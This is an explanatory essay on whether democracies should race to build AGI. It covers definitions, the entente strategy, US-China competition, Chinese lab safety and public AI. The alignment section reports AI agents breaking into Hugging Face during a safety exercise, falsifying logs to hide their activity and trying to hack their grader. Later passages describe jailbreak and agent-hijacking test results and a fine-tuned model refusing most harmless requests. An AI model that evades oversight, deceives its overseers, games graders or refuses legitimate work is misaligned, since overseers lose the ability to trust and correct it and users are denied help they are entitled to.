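# Should democracies race to build AGI for the common benefit?

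## What does it mean for democracies to race to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Many politicians, company heads and scholars expect AGI to give whoever controls it great wealth and military power. Some conclude that democracies should build it before authoritarian states do, so that elected governments set its rules and everyone benefits. Opponents reply that racing makes a dangerous technology more dangerous, and that nothing guarantees everyone would benefit.

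In practice, "democracies" mostly means the United States, the rival is China, and private companies build the technology. Those companies also race one another, and a measure that eases the race between countries may not ease the one between firms. Two of the American firms, OpenAI under Sam Altman and Anthropic under Dario Amodei, make many of the arguments in this debate while also building the technology and earning money from it. Quartz wrote that one of Amodei's essays on the dangers of AI "also reads as a positioning statement".

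### AGI and superintelligence

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more loosely as systems "generally smarter than humans". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used a much stricter definition in 2024. According to MeriTalk, the Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" and pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of systems smarter than Nobel laureates.

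These definitions differ on which work AGI must be able to do (most paid jobs, or every mental task) and whom to compare it with (ordinary workers, or the best person in each field). Because AI abilities are uneven, a model that programs better than nearly all programmers but cannot run a three-month project unaided might meet one definition and not another. There is no agreed test, and no institution has the authority to certify a result. This makes the comparison to a race weaker, since a race normally has a finish line. "Getting there first" has to mean something vaguer, such as being ahead during the years when the systems become powerful enough to shift the balance of power between states. Analysts therefore talk about a lead, measured in months of model capability or in computing power.

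Superintelligence (SI) is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was writing about this kind of AI in November 2026 when he said he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). But US officials now use "superintelligence" for AI of any kind, because President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) shows that when the US and Chinese governments announced talks on AI in September 2026, the White House wrote of "risks and benefits related to SI" and the Chinese State Council of risks and benefits "related to AI". Beijing's foreign ministry answered only that it "respects the US side's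 wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore no evidence that the two sides are negotiating over superintelligence in the strict sense.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers first pre-train the model by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment in an enormous quantity of text, code and images. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next ones slightly better. By the end of pre-training, the model can handle language, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Engineers do not program these abilities by hand, and they cannot identify them simply by inspecting the weights.

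A company can postpone pre-training because it is a large, discrete project with a start date. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment first, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to suit a purpose or a set of values. They show it examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program, called the grader, rewards success. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. Adapting a finished model usually costs a small part of what pre-training did, although the largest companies now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Anyone with a copy of the weights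 can run and modify the model, which is why the debate so often involves theft and open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use.

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Over the past decade, models have improved fairly predictably as developers made them larger and trained them with more data and compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Compute also limits how many copies of a model a company can run and how many experiments its researchers can try. It is the easiest input to AI for a government to count and block, because chips are physical goods and few firms can make the best ones, while ideas spread across borders through published papers. The United States therefore relies on export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries.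 *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House figure that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's compute. That share does not translate directly into a lead in models, because Chinese laboratories have learned to get more out of each chip.

AI systems have also become an input to AI development. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI predicted in *Built for broad benefit* that "AI doing AI research" would determine the pace of progress within a few years. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems build better successors, which then build still better ones. Amodei and OpenAI are describing their own companies' products, but if they are even roughly right, a small lead or a small mistake could grow quickly.

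### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers cannot write an intention into a model's weights. They can only reward behaviour that a grader scores well, and the model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing what they intended. A method that works on this year's model may also fail on the next. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* acknowledges that stronger models will need new alignment techniques, along with tests to show when the current ones are failing.

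In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stressed that nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets and that they also tried to hack the grader.

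Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The Hugging Face attack was an alignment failure that, by Amodei's account, did minimal economic damage and hurt no one. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

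Misuse is a separate danger, in which the system obeys someone who intends harm. Much of the disagreement over racing is about which danger is greater. Those who want democracies to hurry mainly fear a dictator with an obedient AGI, whereas their opponents fear an AGI that obeys nobody, whichever country builds it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, tries to address both fears. He claims that loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds AGI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If no developer yet knows how to control such a system, a careful democratic developer has much less of an advantage over a careless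 rival.

### Five policies that share one word

People use "race" for courses of action that have little in common, and they sometimes defend one with arguments for another. At least five need separating:

- Racing at full speed means building as fast as money and chips allow, through lightly regulated companies or a state crash programme, and treating the rival as a competitor to beat.
- Keeping a lead means moving only as fast as staying ahead requires, with private companies still doing the building, while export controls and tighter security hold the rival back.
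- Building public capacity means that governments fund and run AI models and computing facilities as a public service, at a speed set by public need and with no particular rival in view.
- Pacing while ahead means that the leading companies deliberately slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but by no more than their lead over the rival allows.
- An agreed halt means that nobody, public or private, builds past a chosen limit, and that the rivals become partners who check one another's compliance.

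The Trump administration comes closest to racing at full speed. Trump has refused to slow down because, he says, "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari). Amodei's older proposal, the entente strategy, is a way to keep a lead. A coalition of democracies would gain an advantage and offer others a share of the benefits for joining. Since September 2026 he has combined this strategy with pacing, which he distinguishes from halting model training, and he still wants to maintain export controls. He calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely.

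A country can halt AI development without a treaty. In November 2026, Democratic U.S. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and VOA's report of her appeal mentions no condition that China do the same. A country that stops alone may lose its lead, while a treaty needs a partner and a means of verification.

The boundaries are also unclear in practice. A government that wants only to keep a lead, but cannot tell how close its rival is, has reason to act as if it were racing at full speed. Anthropic's conduct can likewise be described in two ways. Amodei speaks of a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practice is possible and others copy it, and he denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence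 in order to run the race to the top, and so draws its competitors into both races. The two accounts are compatible, since Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Altman (2026) does not repeat this promise in *Our principles*, and expects only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before it proceeds.

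### Three meanings of "common benefit"

The "common benefit" can mean benefit to the builder's own citizens. The White House's summary page for its *AI Action Plan* says victory in AI leads to a golden age "for the American people". The term can also include the citizens of allied democracies. The *AI Action Plan* says in its introduction, as quoted by The Hill, that "the United States and its allies" must win. Or it can mean benefit to everyone. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and Altman writes of a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life".

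An argument for racing may hold for Americans but not for Kenyans. Voters can press their own government to tax and redistribute what AI companies earn, but people abroad have no vote there and would depend on treaties, prices or goodwill. Some of the promised benefits also shrink when others share them. While a cure for a disease works just as well after the whole world has it, military superiority, which the officials listed among the prizes of the race, exists only as long as rivals lack it. People may also benefit from AI without having a say in decisions about it. Altman wants democratic processes to settle the key ones, but Kumari points out that countries outside the two leading powers may have to live with systems shaped by decisions they did not make.

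### Chronology

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI might arrive by 2027 and that the United States had to keep ahead of China. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress. By February 2025 Axios (2025) described "a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China". The Trump administration released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025 (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*), and in its opening pages Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In September 2026, after the Hugging Face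 attack, Amodei called for pacing AI development and Altman agreed (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Later that month Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen in November and, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though neither government put this in a written statement. On 30 November Amodei published his second essay on pacing, with proposals for legislation.

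## Why do some argue that democracies must get there first?

Company heads, a former OpenAI researcher and US officials have all argued that democracies must lead in AI, and each stresses a different part of the case. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI in the coming years, whether or not democracies do.
2. Whoever controls it will gain great economic and military power over those who do not.
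3. Authoritarian rulers would use that power to repress their own people and to coerce other countries.
4. Laws, courts and elections limit what democratic governments can do with the same power.
5. Therefore democracies should build it first and stay ahead.

All four premises are factual claims, although the first three are forecasts that nobody can check yet. To reach the conclusion, supporters must also judge that elected governments should hold such power and that giving it to them is worth the added danger of moving fast. They often leave this value judgement unstated. Someone who fears an uncontrolled AI more than one controlled by a dictator could accept every premise and still reject the conclusion. The argument also assumes that a democratic lead would stop authoritarian rulers from misusing AI, when it might only delay them.

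Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, openly makes the value judgement that responsibility for the rules on AI "should rest with democratically elected governments". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner defends democracy on the grounds that he does not know what the right values are and trusts systems that let people experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could make one man's plan for humanity permanent. The same reasoning counts against any government strong enough to ignore correction, and Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power.

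The premise that somebody else will build powerful AI anyway is mostly a claim about China. According to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, talented laboratories working at the frontier, and Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. But Anthropic also says that these laboratories lack the compute to compete on their own, and that they stay close by smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If so, China's progress depends partly on America's, because each American advance gives Chinese laboratories a better model to copy. Slower American progress would then slow China's too, at least somewhat, which weakens "they will build it anyway" as a reason to hurry.

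### Power over rivals

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, which would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in AI would then equal a lead of decades in weapons. He illustrates such a gap with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with better sensors, aircraft and guided munitions defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers. If AI systems improve themselves very quickly, he adds, a lead of only months might be enough.

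The Gulf War shows that a gap of twenty or thirty years in deployed weapons can decide a war, but not that a year's lead in AI would open such a gap. That also depends on how fast factories and armies turn designs into equipment. Anthropic writes that a regime could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also notes that Anthropic's "weeks" comes from a discussion of weapons development in the war in Ukraine.

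Anthropic's claim is most plausible for hacking, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. Anthropic says that Mythos helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could have used it against American infrastructure. Ding grants that this argument has some validity, because Chinese rules might require a laboratory to report vulnerabilities to the state, though it is unclear whom the rules cover. But he doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and the Firefox fixes are an example of AI helping defenders.

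### Repression without enforcers

A ruler who wants to watch, arrest or shoot large numbers of people needs other people to do it. Police officers, soldiers, censors and informers cost money, and they may leak secrets, desert, refuse an order or join a coup. Anthropic argues that this dependence has always limited the reach of authoritarian rule and that powerful AI may remove that limit.

AI could take over the work of repression in stages. Software that reads every message and monitors every camera lets a small security service watch a whole population. Judging who is disloyal then no longer takes a large staff, and Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems that assess each citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection. Force is the hardest part to automate, but once robotic police and soldiers obey a single leader, he writes, that leader no longer has to fear coups or popular revolts. This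 kind of dictatorship might be permanent, which no past one has been.

Much of this depends on AI that obeys the dictator. He gains little by replacing unreliable officers with AI that pursues its own goals, so the full version of the argument assumes that developers have largely solved alignment. Surveillance depends far less on alignment. A system that flags suspicious messages is useful to a police state even if it is often wrong, because it is willing to arrest innocent people.

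Anthropic's main evidence is Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where most Uyghurs live. The company says that state security agencies there have systematically used facial recognition, biometric data collection and surveillance of communications, which made repression possible on a scale that humans alone could not achieve. Aschenbrenner, writing about China as a whole, lists phone tracking, DNA databases, the internment of a million Uyghurs, citizens recruited to report on their neighbours, and police who summon families when a child abroad attends a protest. These examples are good evidence that a government already using AI for repression would probably use better AI for more of it, but weaker evidence that machines can replace enforcers, because people still do much of the work in Aschenbrenner's examples.

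Anthropic adds that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere suppress dissent, and that a Chinese lead in AI could strengthen repression around the world. Ding shares the worry about surveillance but calls the conclusion about global repression a big leap. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who think that Chinese internet infrastructure is unlikely to make governments more repressive unless they have already embraced authoritarianism. That is some reassurance to people in democracies, but people in Xinjiang already live under an authoritarian government. Facial recognition does not require a frontier model, so an American lead in AI would not by itself make them freer. Those who argue that democracies must get there first need to explain how it would help.

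### What a coalition would do with its lead

Altman's explanation came in a Washington Post article of July 2024. He wrote that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies, which would spread the benefits, and AI that authoritarians use to entrench their power, with "no third option". As Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, he warned that authoritarian governments in the lead could force companies to share user data and could develop new cyberweapons. He proposed a US-led coalition and four steps:

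- tighter security, so that the coalition keeps its lead
- many more data centres and power plants
- clear rules on export controls and foreign investment
- new international bodies to set norms for AI, perhaps modelled on ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses

Altman's proposals are more cooperative than the call for democracies to get there first might suggest. In *Who will control the future of AI?*, he said that setting norms for AI would require an ongoing dialogue with China. He also suggested an investment fund to help countries that commit to democratic rules expand their own computing capacity.

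The fullest plan is the entente strategy, which Amodei set out in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. The name comes from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by default, and it seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore argues that democracies have to secure the advantage deliberately. A coalition of them would protect its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

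The coalition would then use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries access to civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain and no longer competing. At best, he writes, this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He says this would be very difficult and would take extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance the stick and the carrot.

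This plan uses the common benefit as a reward for supporting the coalition. A government that refuses gets less of it, at least until it changes its mind, and so do its citizens, who may have had no say in the refusal. Amodei hopes that everyone eventually joins, but until then the strategy works partly by withholding benefits from some people.

Aschenbrenner argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time for safety. With a lead of only two months, it would have no margin for safety and would rush through the most dangerous period for fear of China. With two years, it could use part of the lead to pause for six months at a critical moment, for instance, or to move compute from capabilities to alignment research. He thinks a treaty made before the United States has such a lead would be unstable, since either side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. Once it is clear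 that the United States will win, he argues, it should offer China the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee of non-interference in return for accepting safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

That guarantee is hard to reconcile with the argument about enforcers. Amodei wants democracies to be strong enough to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. Under the deal in *Situational Awareness*, the CCP would give up competing for military supremacy but keep its hold over its own people, and perhaps gain better tools for maintaining it. The deal might prevent a war, but it would do little about the abuses in Xinjiang.

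### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its paper in May 2026 to persuade American policymakers to act that year. It describes two scenarios for 2028. The company expects AI to have begun transforming the economy and the balance of power by then.

In its preferred scenario, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls, stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models through fraudulent accounts, and promoted American AI at home and abroad. By 2028, US models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the gap is growing. Democracies use that time to set rules and strengthen their cyber defences. The lead also makes the United States a more attractive ally and gives it leverage to win China's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

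In the scenario Anthropic fears, the US government leaves loopholes in its controls open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them in its economy and armed forces faster than its rivals do. Chinese hackers gain access to infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell data centres that run cheaper, second-tier models, especially in poorer countries, which gives the Chinese government influence there.

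When Anthropic published the paper, it estimated the existing lead at several months or more, so its goal is to widen the lead considerably, partly for safety. If the two countries are nearly even, companies will feel pressure to release models without adequate precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A wide lead would relieve that pressure, but it makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it to take more precautions. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that the leader has given up little of it. Four months after the paper was published, Amodei called for pacing, which was a proposal to give up some of the lead for safety.

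Ding mocks the 2028 date as a quiet postponement, because Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027. That is not quite fair, since Anthropic says only that it expects such AI to have arrived by 2028. Ding is more persuasive when he questions the choice between a democratic and an authoritarian AI, each complete from chips to applications. The American company Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

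Two scenarios also leave out a lot, and both assume that American developers keep control of what they build. The Hugging Face attack happened two months after the paper appeared.

The sharpest disagreement is about cooperation. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead. Ding replies that tighter chip controls will make cooperation harder, especially if governments later want to use mechanisms built into the chips to verify agreements. He accepts that the controls might still be worth it, but he wants Anthropic to acknowledge this drawback.

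### Are Chinese laboratories less careful?

Anthropic also argues that China would build advanced AI less safely, a claim that is easier to check. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The figure counts publications, which are an imperfect guide to testing. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025. Its tests have found serious risks, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that most of the reported results are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell which company has which problem. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which presents safety organisation Concordia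 AI's project tracking 15 Chinese and Western developers, notes that the self-assessments companies publish lack common standards and independent verification.

Anthropic's other figure comes from the US government. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its training to refuse. The US reference models complied with 8 per cent. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions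 planted where they would encounter them.

By the time Anthropic repeated the 94 per cent figure, the test was eight months old. A newer test had more mixed results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that a Beijing company released in June 2026. The testers gave the model 30 malicious hacking requests, then tried again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. It refused most requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 public methods for hijacking an agent succeeded against it. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

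The results for biology partly reflect how CAISI ran the test. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may apply in its service, and warns that Z.ai's service might give different results. The American models had their developers' filters switched on. But anyone can run an open-weight model without filters and train away its refusals, so testing the model without filters is a fair way to measure what a criminal could obtain. That makes the decision to publish weights at least as important as how well a model refuses. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models. However, according to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models private, and OpenAI has published open-weight models too.

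Safety rankings of AI companies do not divide neatly by country. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first overall, and the three companies that failed were DeepSeek in China, xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that no Chinese company had kept the voluntary safety commitments it signed after the 2024 Seoul summit, though it also found patchy compliance elsewhere. However, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of the Chinese government's AI safety framework treats catastrophic risks in more depth than the first.

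On this evidence, the most careful American companies are ahead of their Chinese counterparts, most clearly in what they publish and in blocking dangerous biology questions. That is a reason to prefer those particular companies, but a race between countries doesn't ensure that one of these companies will win.

Chinese models also reflect their government's politics, which bears on Anthropic's claim that the country that builds AI shapes its values. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American models did. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Other developers can change an open-weight model's values after its release. Perplexity, for example, once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that had been trained further to remove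 the censorship.

### The US government's version

Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" relies only on the premise about power. Xi Jinping could say the same and conclude that China must get there first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued similarly in 2025, saying the DeepSeek tests showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The administration has adopted much of the programme that Anthropic and OpenAI recommend. It promotes exports of American AI, and the White House science office has issued a memo on distillation attacks. The administration also negotiates with its rival, and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a resulting understanding on military AI. The administration evidently believes it can compete at full speed and still make limited agreements, whereas Aschenbrenner would wait to bargain until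 America had clearly won.

### Who profits from the case

The companies that make this argument would earn money if governments acted on it. Altman's plan calls for public-private partnerships to build data centres, which OpenAI needs. Anthropic asks Washington to restrict Chinese laboratories' access to chips, stop the laboratories from copying its models and help sell American AI abroad, all of which would weaken its cheaper competitors. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University.

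The Center for AI Policy's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) described Altman's proposals as a request for government money without concrete safety measures. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Ding worries that there are too few critics, because many people with the expertise to challenge Anthropic's paper work for the company or hope to.

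The companies answer that they need commercial success to do good. Altman wrote that nations and technologists with a lead have a responsibility to use it for a more democratic world. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", which works only if the careful company succeeds. He has also asked for limits that could cost Anthropic business with customers such as the Pentagon. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

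The forecasts that create the most urgency, of decisive military power and a window that closes within about two years, come largely from people who stand to gain if others believe them. A financial interest does not make an argument false, and some of the evidence, such as the jailbreak tests, does not come from the companies. The race to the top does not remove this conflict of interest, because a company that must stay at the frontier to set a good example will always have a reason to conclude that staying there is right.

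## How could a free society build and adapt advanced AI for the public?

Some scholars want governments to build part of the technology themselves, rather than leave it to private companies as the case for reaching AGI first does. They argue that a country without its own experts, compute and models cannot judge the AI it depends on and has little influence over how that AI behaves. Such a country may also lose access to that AI. *Apertus 2.0*, a report in the Swiss newspaper Blick, gives the example of June 2026, when Anthropic blocked access to Claude because of US export controls.

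### A network of public-interest laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposed that a group of democracies set up laboratories to defend humanity against "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not anyone intended them to. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, expects some government, company or criminal group to ignore even good regulation. People facing a hostile AI smarter than they are would then need equally capable AI on their side.

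The laboratories would be independent non-profits, funded mostly by governments. Investors would push for whatever sells, and an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. A single government might turn the AI against other countries or its own political opponents. Bengio therefore wants an umbrella organisation to coordinate the laboratories, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing resources. It would also work with a global body that includes non-democracies. If one laboratory created a rogue AI, or its country stopped being a democracy, the others would have AI of similar ability. The laboratories would share any safe by-products, such as advances in medicine, with outside researchers and companies.

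Amodei's entente strategy also relies on a coalition of democracies, but it aims at military superiority. Bengio would forbid his laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance, because that would stimulate an arms race. But he also wants them to work closely with their countries' security agencies, and to keep their defensive methods and any advances in AI capability secret from everyone outside the network. To the Chinese government, these would look like secret laboratories in rival countries trying to build AI smarter than anyone else's. The ban on dominance would reassure that government, or the voters paying for the laboratories, only if they could check that the laboratories obeyed it.

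### The case for public AI

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, reply to Altman's claim that there is "no third option" besides American-led and authoritarian AI. Their third option is public AI. The government would own and run some of the data centres, data sets and models that AI needs, alongside private ones. It would also regulate AI companies much as it has regulated railways and telephone networks. American law once banned railways from owning companies whose goods they carried, such as coal producers, because a railway that owned a coal producer could overcharge rival producers. A similar rule could keep chip makers, cloud providers and model developers under separate ownership.

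Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, uses the term more widely. According to the Economic Security Project, an American non-profit, it means any effort that promotes public goods, public orientation and public use, which could include work by charities and start-ups.

The most practical part of Sitaraman and Pascal's plan is for the government to hire people who can build AI systems. A government that contracts out all its technical work gradually loses the ability to tell good work from bad. Officials with technical skills can judge a contractor's product and price, and the government can negotiate from a stronger position because it could do the work itself. The plan also addresses firms that withhold a service for political reasons. Elon Musk, who controls the satellite network Starlink, acknowledged withholding its service to thwart a Ukrainian attack.

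By this standard, the American programmes of 2024 were only partly public. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers access to computing power, depended on the dominant AI companies to contribute some of it. A contractor developed the Pentagon's platform for building AI models, and the platform ran on a private cloud.

Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* that papers like the one he critiques are often full of misunderstandings and ideas that are six months out of date. He may be right, but such errors are likely when too few people in public policy know the technology, which is the problem Sitaraman and Pascal want to fix.

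Public ownership alone does not make AI democratic. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares the programmes of nine governments, including China's. The four models it identifies, as listed by the Economic Security Project, include outsourcing, "State-Corporate Fusion" and services that the state provides itself. Sitaraman and Pascal concede that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, so they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for any public system.

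### What fine-tuning can and cannot do

Few governments can afford to pre-train a frontier model, but many can adapt an existing one. An agency that does so has to choose a base model, collect data and decide whose values the model should follow. It also inherits any faults in the base model.

The base model largely determines how capable the adapted one can be. The strongest models are mostly closed, so the company keeps the weights and offers the model only through its own service, which it can change or withdraw. An agency can run an open-weight model on its own machines, which protects confidential documents, but it often cannot inspect the training data. Developers of a fully open model also publish the training data and code. AI Singapore based one version of SEA-LION, its project for Southeast Asian languages, on a fully open model, Switzerland's Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore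 says in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) that researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model.

The agency then needs examples of the task done well. The Swiss canton of Ticino is moving its translation of administrative documents to Apertus, and its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in several languages. The Swiss AI Initiative, which develops Apertus, says the canton's in-house translation uses a fine-tuned version of the model. Translation suits fine-tuning because a multilingual government already has many human-translated documents. Fine-tuning is harder for tasks that lack such examples.

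Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good answer. Usually the people who write the examples and scoring instructions decide this out of public view. The Apertus developers publish a charter of principles and measure how closely their models follow it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model's score for following the charter rose from 41.7 to 72.2 per cent between the first stage of fine-tuning and the last. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, stayed between 31 and 33 per cent, when guessing would earn about 25, but its mathematics and planning improved. Fine-tuning can therefore improve more than how closely a model follows a charter, though it mainly helps the model use what it has already learnt.

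As a side effect, it also raised the larger model's refusals from 2.9 to 67.6 per cent on a test made up mostly of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Xu and colleagues note that some of those requests deserve a refusal, but a public service that turned away so many reasonable questions would soon lose users.

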